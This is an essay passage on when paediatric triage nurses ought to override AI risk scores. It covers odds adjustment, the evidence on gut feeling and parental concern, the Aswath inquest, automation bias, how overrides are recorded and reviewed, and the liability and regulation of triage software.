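Kempt and Nagel believe that a doctor who rejects another doctor's opinion must justify doing so. It is reasonable to ask the same of a nurse who overrides the score, but this can make the wrong choice easier. Funer and Wiesing warn that people who disagree with an AI recommendation often have to produce far more evidence than the recommendation was based on, while those who agree are seldom asked for any. If the nurse has to defend moving the boy to level 2 but could leave him at level 4 without explaining why, she has an incentive to neglect her duty to him. She should be as ready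 to explain why she accepted a low level for a limp child as why she changed it.

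## When to override at the triage desk

A nurse who must override a score on good grounds, and otherwise leave it alone, needs a quick way to tell which applies. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, argue that nurses should verify, question and sometimes override what triage software recommends, but they give no method for choosing between these at a busy desk. A nurse could take the following steps:

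1. Check that the details behind the score are right.
2. Look for anything important that the software has no input for.
3. Ask whether anyone has tested the software on children like this one.
4. Decide on a triage level.
5. Make sure that somebody acts on it.
6. Set a time to look at the child again.

Suppose a four-year-old girl arrives with a fever and a cough, and the software puts her risk of serious illness at 2%. The nurse first checks the entries. If a colleague typed the girl's age as 14, the software compared her heart rate with the normal range for a 14-year-old. If she was screaming when the nurse measured her heart rate, the reading may be too high. Correcting an entry and running the software again is not an override, because the new recommendation also comes from the software.

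The nurse can't correct every error at the desk, since a pulse oximeter that reads too high on dark skin will probably do so again on a second try. Luo and Lu cite an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings. If a dark-skinned child is working hard to breathe, a normal oxygen reading should not reassure the nurse much.

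The third step comes before the decision because any adjustment starts from the score. If nobody had tested the software on children of the girl's age, adjusting the 2% for the nurse's observations would not make it reliable, and the nurse should choose a triage level as she would without the software.

### Working from a score of 2%

Suppose the software puts a four-year-old girl's risk of serious illness at 2%. It has been tested on children her age, and her data were entered correctly. The nurse notices that the girl's skin is mottled, but the software has no input for this sign. If, among children with the same score, mottled skin is ten times as common in those who are seriously ill as in the rest, her odds of serious illness rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a risk of about 17%.

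Now suppose that her skin looks normal and she is chatting to her brother, and that this halves the odds to 1:98, a risk of about 1%. The nurse's decision should depend on the department's cut-off for level 2. The table compares the invented department's 5% cut-off with the 0.33% that follows from counting a miss as 300 times as bad as a false flag.

| What the nurse adds to the score | Risk | Cut-off of 5% | Cut-off of 0.33% |
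|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | may wait | see now |
| Mottled skin | 17% | see now | see now |
| Chatting to her brother | 1% | may wait | see now |

If the cut-off is 5%, the nurse must move the girl up because of her mottled skin. If it is 0.33%, the software has already recommended level 2, and the girl's cheerfulness doesn't justify moving her down because her risk is still three times the cut-off. To move her down, the nurse would need a reassuring sign, or several independent ones, strong enough to divide the odds by more than six.

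The girl is 99% likely to be fine, but if nurses move every child who is probably well down the queue, they will in effect replace the department's cut-off with a much higher one.

### Counting the same sign twice

Suppose the girl would have scored 0.5% with a normal heart rate, but the software multiplied her odds by four because of her fast pulse, giving her a score of 2%. If a nurse who is worried by the pulse multiplies the odds by four again, the risk comes out at about 7%. The girl now appears to be above the 5% cut-off, although the nurse has learned nothing new about her.

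Checking the list of inputs prevents the most obvious cases of double counting, but only if it is the list for the tool in use. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a prediction rule for family doctors that rules out serious infection when four features are absent: breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5 °C, diarrhoea in a child aged one to two and a half, and the clinician's own gut feeling. A doctor who overrode this rule because of a bad feeling about a child would be counting that feeling twice.

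Different signs can also overlap in what they indicate. Mottled skin and slow capillary refill both suggest poor circulation, so a child with one often has the other. Suppose each sign is ten times as common in seriously ill children as in other children. Multiplying the odds by ten for one sign raises a score of 2% to about 17%, and doing so again for the other raises it to 67%. But if the second sign almost always accompanies the first, it adds little information, and the score should stay close to 17%. When several signs point to one problem, the nurse should count only the strongest and treat the others as confirmation that she has seen it correctly.

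### What a gut feeling is worth

Often a nurse can't name a sign at all. The best-known study of this is *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2012), which covered 3,890 children aged up to 16 who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious on the history and examination, and separately whether he or she felt that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

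The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 46 of the 3,369, and two of those 46 (one in 23) were among the six. The feeling was about 25 times as common in the six as in the other children (a likelihood ratio of 25.5).

That ratio rests on two children, and it would have been about half as large if the doctors had felt uneasy about only one of them. The confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. For a child who scores 0.5%, a ratio of 25.5 gives a risk of about 11%, but a ratio of 7.9 gives about 4%, so the study doesn't show whether a gut feeling alone should take such a child past a 5% cut-off. The doctors had also finished examining the child, whereas a triage nurse has not.

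Other studies are less favourable. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that clinicians had this feeling more often about feverish children who had a serious bacterial infection, but that it was of limited use in predicting one, especially when it came from paediatricians in training. In Flanders, junior doctors had gut feelings more often than senior doctors, with similar accuracy. A department therefore has no firm basis for discounting a junior nurse's unease or relying on a senior nurse's.

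*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections in English general practice. Clinicians' gut feelings tended to arise from things they had recorded, such as pallor, fast breathing, fever and low energy. After adjustment for such factors, gut feeling was not associated with a return visit for a worsening illness. This suggests that a nurse should ask herself what prompted a hunch. The software has probably already counted fast breathing, but it may not include pallor, which she can treat as she would mottled skin.

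In the Flemish study, nine of the 21 children admitted to hospital with a serious infection were not referred at the first visit, and the doctor had had a gut feeling about four of those nine. Van den Bruel and colleagues think such a feeling should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. At the triage desk, this would mean that a senior nurse reassesses the child within minutes, even if the hunch is too weak to justify moving the child to the front of the queue.

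### What a worried parent adds

In Flanders, one of the strongest triggers for a doctor's gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. There has been little direct evidence on how often such parents are right. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, a literature review, found only one study that measured the accuracy of parental concern in sepsis, and that study used the same group of Flemish children.

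*When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, which the team published in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Staff at their Melbourne hospital asked parents, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs taken after triage. Over 26 months, they recorded almost 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children. Of the children whose parents were worried, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others.

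*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal of the study by Don't Forget the Bubbles, reports that the odds of intensive care were 4.04 times as high if a parent was worried, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for vital signs, triage level, age and other factors. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* uses the unadjusted figure, saying that such children were about four times more likely to need intensive care. That figure correctly describes the children of worried parents, but a nurse judging how much a parent's worry adds to an existing score should use a figure closer to 1.72.

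The girl's score is an average over children with worried and unworried parents, but both odds ratios compare one group with the other, so neither can be applied directly to her odds. About a fifth of the children had a parent who said yes at least once. Allowing for that, a yes would multiply the average child's odds by about 2.6 using the unadjusted figures, or about 1.5 using the adjusted ratio. The first would raise a 2% score to 5%, the invented department's cut-off, and the second would raise it only to 3%. The true value for a triage score may lie in between, because the adjustment included the triage level, which may already reflect a nurse's response to the parent.

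By the same reasoning, if a parent says they aren't worried, a risk score of 2% falls only to about 1.3%, before any adjustment for vital signs. That would not justify moving the child down past a cut-off of 0.33%.

These calculations assume that the Melbourne results apply to the triage desk, which is doubtful. Only a third of eligible visits had a recorded answer, and the study excluded children with no vital signs recorded after triage, so those included were probably sicker than average. Staff asked each family about eight times on average, whereas a triage nurse asks once. Where both worry and abnormal vital signs occurred, the worry came first in 19% of cases, by a median of more than seven hours, many of which must have been spent on a ward. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found parental concern of little use in predicting serious bacterial infection in feverish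 children.

Even so, the method is worth copying. Staff asked every family the same question, with translation when needed, so the answer depended less on who was confident enough to complain. If a family says yes, the nurse should ask what has changed, because a reply such as "she's never this quiet" may describe a sign that the software doesn't have.

### The death of Aishwarya Aswath

Staff can record a parent's concern without acting on it. Seven-year-old Aishwarya Aswath died of sepsis at Perth Children's Hospital on 3 April 2021. No AI was involved. *Inquest into the Death of Aishwarya Aswath CHAVITTUPARA* (Coroner's Court of Western Australia, 2023) summarises the coroner's account.

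Aishwarya's parents brought her in at about 5:30 pm because her forehead was hot and her hands were cold. The triage nurse thought she probably had a viral stomach illness and placed her in category 4, meaning a doctor should see her within an hour. According to the law firm PM Lawyers' account of the finding, *Coroner delivers findings into the tragic death of Aishwarya* (2023), the nurse was alone behind the desk and did not touch her. The hospital did not usually take vital signs at that point.

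Aishwarya's mother soon told a clerk she was worried about the girl's eyes. A doctor looked at them briefly, without knowing about her other symptoms, and found nothing alarming. A minute or so later her mother approached the desk again, and a nurse came to take the girl's vital signs. The nurse decided to put her ahead of ten other patients and planned to give her fluids and ibuprofen, but then had to leave for about an hour to do other work. The treatment did not start, and nobody entered the measurements in the record until about 6.45 pm. When another nurse came at 7.05, Aishwarya was too weak to take the medicine without help, and she died that evening.

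According to Countryman's *Explosive report into death of seven-year-old Aishwarya Aswath reveals shocking details*, the hospital's internal review counted five occasions on which Aishwarya's parents had raised concerns, and noted that they were never aggressive. PM Lawyers add that a sign at the entrance about abusive behaviour had made them careful about how they sought attention. The New Daily's *Aishwarya Aswath report finds ‘cascade of missed opportunities’ at Perth Children’s Hospital* (2021) reports that staff described her mother as "anxious ++" but gave parental concern a score of zero.

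The coroner found a small possibility that urgent treatment soon after Aishwarya arrived could have prevented her death. One expert witness thought it unlikely, on the balance of probabilities, that the outcome would have been different. The New Daily's headline, *Perth hospital’s inadequate staffing made girl’s sepsis death a certainty* (2023), therefore goes well beyond the finding. The article reports that the coroner made no adverse comment against individual staff and considered the roster inadequate for the demand.

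The nurse moved Aishwarya up the queue, but this made no difference to her care for more than an hour. Moving a child up when a parent is worried helps only if someone is free to act on it, so a nurse who overrides should name the person who will see the child and the time by which they will do so. If she is called away, somebody else has to take over that task and be told the reason for concern, which was missing from the handover in Perth.

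The case is also relevant to the first step of the procedure. Her heart rate was 150 and her breathing rate 44, above the older Emergency Severity Index limits of 140 and 30 for her age. Software might have flagged those figures, but nobody had measured them at the desk, and a tool with an input for parental concern would have received a zero. The coroner recommended that the hospital consider taking observations at triage, or within half an hour, for children with stomach symptoms. Another reason to do so is that doctors in the Flemish study were less likely to have a gut feeling about children with diarrhoea, even though it can be an early symptom of sepsis.

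Reassessment works best if the nurse is prepared to change her mind. Hughes, writing for Don't Forget the Bubbles, describes how nurses under pressure can hold on to a first impression and stop looking too soon. Before repeating the vital signs, a nurse could decide what result would make her raise the child's triage level, so that she does not explain away a slightly worse reading.

### Three rules for combining two judgements

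A department can also decide in advance what happens when the nurse's assessment and the software's score conflict. It could move a child up the queue if either indicates urgency, require both to do so, or leave the decision to the nurse. Goto and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.83 for the neural network, compared with 0.54 and 0.91 for conventional triage.

Suppose that the nurse's errors and the risk score's errors are independent. If either can move a child up the queue, a critically ill child waits only when both miss her, which happens in 0.22 × 0.46, or 10%, of cases, so this rule finds 90% of critically ill children. If both must agree to move a child up, the rule finds 0.78 × 0.54, or 42%. The table gives the results for 10,000 children, 30 of them critically ill.

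| Rule | Critically ill children found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Either may move a child up | 27 | about 2,440 |
| Both must agree | 13 | about 150 |
| Nurse decides and ignores the score | 16 | about 900 |
| Software decides | 23 | about 1,700 |

Compared with the nurse alone, the first rule finds about 11 more critically ill children but adds about 1,540 false flags, or 143 for each extra child. Compared with the software alone, it adds about 210 false flags for each extra child. A department that counts a miss as 300 times as bad as a false flag should accept both increases, while one that uses a ratio of 100 should accept neither.

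The third rule, "the clinician decides", is harder to assess because a nurse who sees the score will not ignore it completely. When the score and her own judgement differ, always choosing the more urgent level gives the results of the first rule, and always choosing the less urgent level gives those of the second. The third rule could therefore find anywhere from 42% to 90% of critically ill children, and a department that adopts it has not yet decided how its nurses should handle these differences.

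In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the nurse and the software rely on many of the same vital signs, and a nurse who sees the score first may adjust her view towards it. Suppose the software catches 90% of the critically ill children whom the nurses catch, instead of 78%. The first rule then finds 83% of critically ill children, only five percentage points more than the software alone. If the software caught every child whom the nurses caught, the nurses would add none. False flags overlap too, so the first rule would produce fewer of them than if the mistakes were independent, but a department can learn how many fewer only by comparing both judgements on its own patients.

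### Easy to move up, harder to move down

The first rule makes it easy to override the score to move a child up the queue and forbids overriding it to move a child down, because missing a seriously ill child is usually worse than a false alarm. The main objection is that every child who moves up pushes others back.

The objection is right that moving one child up the queue doesn't reduce the total wait, but it can still reduce harm. If one doctor spends 20 minutes with each child, moving a girl ahead of ten others shortens her wait by 200 minutes and lengthens each of theirs by 20. Suppose she has a 17% risk of serious illness, the other ten average 1%, and delay is equally harmful to any child who is seriously ill. Moving her up then prevents 17 times as much expected harm as it causes. If her risk is also 1%, the move prevents no harm overall and is unfair to the ten.

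Letting a nurse easily move a child up the queue is defensible when the nurse has found something that sets that child apart from the children who would be overtaken. Overrides should meet the same standard as the score. If a department's cut-off is a 5% risk of serious illness, a sign should justify moving children up only if at least one in 20 of those moved because of it is seriously ill.

The objection is more serious when many children move up. Under the first rule, the nurse or the software flags almost a quarter of all children, so a critically ill child has to wait behind more flagged children. In the earlier example, a girl arrives behind twelve well children with one doctor on duty, and she waits four hours if nobody flags her.

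| Rule | Chance that she is flagged | Flagged children ahead of her | Her average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may move a child up | 90% | 3 | 78 minutes |
| Software decides | 78% | 2 | 84 minutes |
| Nurse decides and ignores the score | 54% | 1 | 121 minutes |
| Both must agree | 42% | 0 | 139 minutes |

Even with the longer queue, she does best on average under the first rule, but she gains only six minutes over the software alone. That gain disappears if the errors overlap as much as in the example above. The other children also wait longer, so forbidding every downward override is hard to justify.

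A guarded downward override keeps more of the benefit. When the software recommends level 2 and the nurse thinks the child can wait, a senior nurse would take a quick look and decide whether to confirm the lower priority. If the software's and the nurse's errors are independent, about 1,550 of the 10,000 children would need this check, 11 of them critically ill. If the senior nurse sends half of the well children back to wait and keeps nine in ten of the ill ones at level 2, the department finds 26 of the 30 critically ill children, with about 1,670 false flags. The girl's average wait falls to about 67 minutes. In a department that sees 250 children a day, the checks would take a senior nurse almost two hours a day, at three minutes each.

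The result depends on how well the senior nurse checks. If she kept only half of the ill children at the higher level, the girl's average wait would rise to 96 minutes, and the department would do better to forbid downward overrides. So before confirming one, the senior nurse should know why the software flagged the child, repeat any abnormal measurement and ask the parent whether the child is getting worse. If she is still unsure, the child should keep the higher level.

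## Making override possible and answering for it

A nurse can have a duty to override the score only if she is able to. The software must let her change the level, and she needs time to look at the child, a way to know what the score leaves out, and confidence that the hospital won't punish her for an honest mistake. A hospital that withholds any of these can't fairly blame her for accepting a wrong recommendation.

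### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing how their answers change. The clearest recent figures come from outside triage.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) measured how accurately people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by about as much (13.0 points) but fell by twice as much (9.6 points). On these figures, the advice improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time, or 42% of the time for students. Automation bias is therefore a poor reason to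 hide a good score from nurses. But the harm falls on the patients the software gets wrong, who are the ones overrides should protect.

Warning people that a system can make mistakes may not be enough to stop them from following its bad advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), people sorted samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated system that gave wrong advice about one type of sample. They misclassified 4% of those samples without advice, 35% with advice, and 32% with advice and a warning that the system could make mistakes. The warning had more effect in a second phase, when the error rate was 24% for people who had received advice without a warning, 15% for those who had also been warned, and 6% for those who had worked without advice.

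Experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

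A triage nurse would see wrong advice much less often. In the hypothetical department, four of the 800 children with low scores are seriously ill. A nurse who sees 32 low-scoring children in a shift will see a seriously ill one about once every six shifts, and in between she will learn that low scores are safe to accept.

An on-screen explanation may not help the nurse either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. For the limp eighteen-month-old whom the software placed at level 4, the explanation would probably list his normal heart rate and breathing, which are accurate and would reassure her. A short notice that the score does not account for how a child looks would be more useful. The review also reports that people defer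 more when advice is harder to check, and this notice would tell her what to check.

Time pressure makes checking harder. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used triage software. They write that a triage nurse has three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. Some nurses liked the software because it shortened their decisions, while others feared that a complicated screen would add to the pressure. One said that nurses would trust AI more if they knew how it reached its judgements. Interviews can't measure how often haste leads a nurse to accept a wrong level, but they suggest that a nurse who uses the software to save time is unlikely to spend that time questioning it.

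Loss of skill is a slower problem. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their centres began using AI for other colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If triage nurses lose skill in the same way, a department could come to depend on their overrides while they gradually get worse at making them.

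*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, May 2026) argues that human review is a flawed safeguard for these systems, though the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. It says this review relies on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software, and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

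In one example, a doctor thinks a thyroid lump is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Similarly, a triage nurse can accept a suggested level 4 with one click, but raising it to level 2 means finding a room and perhaps defending her choice to a busy doctor.

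This is a strong argument against relying on nurses as the last line of defence, but their checks still have value. If nurses caught only one of the four seriously ill children with low scores, the department would miss three instead of four. It would be a mistake to accept a worse scoring tool on the assumption that nurses will catch all four.

### Whether nurses feel safe to disagree

A nurse may notice an error and still say nothing. Psychological safety, a term from research on teams, is the belief that people can speak up without being blamed or humiliated. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies this concept to nurses' ability to use, question, override or report concerns about triage software.

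In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that were piloting the same system. The software recommended one of four levels, and the nurse made the final decision. All the nurses had used it for at least three months. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety scored 0.40 higher on favourable attitudes towards the software, after allowing for how well it fitted the work and how explainable it was. Nurses with favourable attitudes were also more likely to intend to use it.

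Perceived risk covered clinical error, unclear law and professional accountability. Higher perceived risk seemed to weaken the link between liking the software and intending to use it, but the effect was small and its confidence interval included zero, so there may be no effect. All the answers came from one questionnaire given at one time, which can exaggerate the links between them.

The survey measured whether nurses wanted to use the software, but a hospital also needs to know whether they would override it when they should. A nurse who fears blame might avoid the software, or she might follow it every time because a shared mistake feels safer than one of her own. Following it every time would look like successful adoption. Hospitals should therefore promise in advance not to discipline nurses for an honest acceptance or an honest, recorded override, even if the decision turns out to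 be wrong.

### What to record and what to review

A hospital's records usually contain the triage level the software recommended and the final level. To tell whether the software changed the nurse's mind, a reviewer also needs the level she chose before she saw the score.

| Nurse's first level | Recommended level | Final level | How it looks without the first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Override |
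| 2 | 4 | 4 | Acceptance |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Acceptance |

The second row is the worrying one. The nurse recognised that the limp boy was urgent and then deferred to the AI, but an ordinary record would look the same if she had never noticed anything wrong. The X-ray experiment could measure this kind of switching only because people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

Entering a first level also keeps nurses in practice. At five seconds a child, a department that sees 250 children a day would spend about 20 minutes on it. But busy nurses may enter a placeholder, such as level 3 for every child, to see the recommendation sooner. A department can detect this by comparing first levels on quiet and busy shifts. Nurses should skip the step for a child who needs immediate treatment.

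A short reason for each override shows why the nurse disagreed with the software. The screen could offer a few choices: a sign the software doesn't take into account, a wrong entry, a type of child nobody has tested it on, pain, a parent's concern, or a hunch. The department could then learn, for example, that overrides for limpness identify many ill children but overrides for a fast pulse identify hardly any. A free-text box would give more detail but make overriding more tiring. The software should also require a reason when a nurse accepts a less urgent level than she first chose.

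The third design is to review what happened to the children afterwards. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the two children in the earlier example whom both the nurses and the software sent to wait. For every 1,000 visits, reviewers could examine all 20 seriously ill children, perhaps 50 overrides that moved a child between "see now" and "can wait", and 50 acceptances chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this would take about 20 hours.

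Outcomes can mislead reviewers. If the nurse moves the limp boy up the queue, a doctor gives him fluids and he goes home well, her override may look like a false alarm. Reviewers who know that a child died will find it hard not to think the danger was obvious. They should therefore first judge the decision by what the nurse could have known at the desk, then look at the outcome.

The triage levels that staff assign before seeing the risk score are the most informative record for detecting automation bias, and case reviews are the only way to find out whether overrides help. A department with little time should collect these first levels on a random sample of shifts and review the case of every seriously ill child, rather than ask for long justifications that nobody reads.

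### Why a target override rate misleads

Managers may want a single number, such as the share of recommendations that nurses override. Suppose three departments each see 1,000 children, and in each the software gives low scores to 800, four of whom are seriously ill.

| Department | Low-scoring children moved up | Override rate among them | Seriously ill children found |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
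| Y | 40 | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| Z | 8 | 1% | 3 of 4 |

Under a 5% target for the override rate, X and Y would look equally good and Z would look worse, even though Z found as many ill children as X and delayed far fewer others. A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that the nurses have stopped thinking, and a high rate can mean that the software is bad or that the nurses resent it.

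A target override rate would also change what nurses do. A nurse who had to meet a minimum could move up a few well children at the end of a shift. If there were a maximum, she might leave a limp child at level 4 because she had already used up her overrides. The right rate also changes whenever the software changes. If the developers added an input for limpness, nurses would have fewer good reasons to override.

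Two other figures are more useful than the override rate: the share of seriously ill, low-scoring children whom nurses moved up, and the share of children moved up who were seriously ill. A department that sees four seriously ill, low-scoring children a month would need about a year's data to estimate the first with any confidence. The override rate is still worth watching for sudden changes, since a drop from 5% to 1% in a week may mean that a new screen has made overriding harder.

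### Dividing responsibility

Suppose the limp boy waits three hours at level 4 and suffers lasting harm. If the nurse saw that he was limp, had a senior colleague beside her and accepted the score to avoid an argument, she is responsible for that choice. If she was alone with 30 families and no doctor answered her calls, the hospital is more responsible than she is. If the vendor knew that its model missed dehydrated toddlers and left this out of the instructions, the vendor is responsible for withholding information the hospital and the nurse needed.

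These responsibilities can exist together. A vendor's failure doesn't excuse a nurse who ignored a plain sign, and her failure doesn't excuse a hospital that bought software without evidence in children. Amelie Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, proposes asking who had material control over the risk and who was best placed to monitor and reduce it. For a triage score, this usually means that:

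- the vendor answers for the model, its known limits and its updates;
- the hospital answers for the choice of tool, the cut-offs, local testing, staffing and review;
- the nurse answers for what she saw and what she did about it with the time and authority she had.

The hospital has the broadest duties because it alone controls both the software's use and the nurse's working conditions. It also has the most paperwork, more than any triage nurse could check herself. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them required by law, according to Berz.

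### Whether declining to follow the score can be negligent

Legal liability is narrower than moral responsibility. In English law, a claimant must prove that the clinician fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In Bolitho, which concerned a child who died after doctors did not intubate him, the court added that the opinion must have a logical basis.

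Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require superior technology in certain areas of diagnosis. She disagrees that statistical superiority is enough to justify such a requirement. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and courts judge individual decisions. A rule based only on average accuracy could also harm patients with rare conditions, or from groups underrepresented in the training data, to benefit everyone else.

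In Berz's view, a duty to follow an AI recommendation could arise only if:

- the tool has regulatory approval and suits this patient;
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, has endorsed it, or its use has become accepted professional practice;
- the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, the nurse may override the recommendation if she can give a clinical reason. Berz would not accept "mere unease" as a reason for declining to use an endorsed tool, so a nurse with only a hunch should look again for a sign she can record.

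The conditions are unlikely to hold for a triage tool with little evidence in children, so a nurse who declines to follow it for a recorded reason is unlikely to be negligent on this argument. She could still be negligent for other reasons, for example if she sent a child to wait without taking their temperature.

The risk of following a wrong score is more immediate. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool would usually count as reasonable, but it may be negligent if the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope, if nobody had validated it for patients of that kind, or if its output contradicted clinical signs. Berz is especially wary of tools designed to speed up work by sorting patients, which can't relieve clinicians of responsibility for what the sorting misses. A nurse who left the limp boy at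 level 4 because of the score would be open to a claim of negligence, since the score contradicted his clinical signs. The same would apply if the tool had not been validated in toddlers.

She might still escape liability, because the family would have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. With expert evidence like that given at the Perth inquest, a claim could fail even if the care was poor. Escaping liability would not make the delay acceptable, so hospitals shouldn't judge the safety of their triage by court cases.

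The outcome of such a claim can depend on records. Berz discusses *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court drew no such inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that hospitals should record both what the AI recommended and how the clinician responded, since a court may otherwise hold the missing record against them. Long storage matters for children's records because, in England, a person injured at the age of two can usually sue until the age of 21.

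### What regulators require

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. These articles come close to the principle that people have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it.

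The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in *The National Law Review*, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that introduces triage software now can't rely on the Act to have made the software safe, though it could adopt the requirements early.

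A 2024 US federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals that receive federal health funding to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This requirement covers almost any paediatric triage score, because age is an input. It is less suited to finding a score that works badly for children with blank medical records, because a blank record is not a listed characteristic. The general ban would still apply if the effect was discriminatory.

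The other direction is device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. A nurse with three minutes can hardly review the basis of a random forest's score. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, but the requirement for independent review remains in the statute. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated. Children may therefore have the least outside protection when the hospital treating them built the score itself.

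### Fair procedures for families

Families can't judge whether a queue is fair if they don't know how it works. Battisti and Camporesi (2023), in *Different emergency departments, different triage systems*, observe that triage criteria are rarely public and vary between hospitals, so patients with the same condition in Bristol and Leeds may get different priorities. They propose five requirements for fair triage procedures: publicity, accessibility, relevance, standardizability and accountability. These build on "accountability for reasonableness", Norman Daniels and James Sabin's account of how institutions can legitimately limit care.

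A department could apply the five principles to a risk score. Publicity would mean publishing the cut-offs and the outcome the score predicts. Accessibility would mean explaining them in words and languages parents understand. Relevance would rule out inputs unrelated to how much a child could lose by waiting. Standardizability would count against fitting the cut-offs to each hospital's past habits, which one American system does. Accountability would require a named person to answer for the results.

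A hospital could meet all five and still use a bad score. For example, it could publish, explain and standardise a cut-off that leaves too many ill children waiting. But publication would let parents and outside experts find the mistake, which they can't do while the vendor keeps the cut-off secret.

### Whether to tell parents about the software

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians have no ethical duty to disclose that software informed their judgement. He answers four arguments for such a duty.

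The first argument is that the software is risky. He replies that a hospital should fix an unsafe tool or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility for it away from the people who can reduce it. Doctors are not obliged to disclose their own implicit biases either. The second argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI, based on reasonable fears about its effect on society. He thinks such a right would be far too broad, since patients could use it to refuse any practice whose social effects worried them.

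The third argument is that AI use is material to patients' decisions. Hatherley, following the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, replies that the software is like a doctor's half-remembered lectures and recent cases, which nobody expects her to list. What patients want to know can't settle what is material, because in a homophobic society many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay. The fourth argument is that software has values built into it, such as favouring a longer life over a more comfortable one. Hatherley replies that textbooks do too, and that a clinician who knows about those values can still discuss the options with the patient.

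He also fears that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid blame for tools they should never have introduced. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) raise a related concern in the title of *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* and call for ethicists to separate respect for autonomy from the duties to benefit patients and treat them justly. A notice in the waiting room would not make it acceptable to use a score that misses ill babies.

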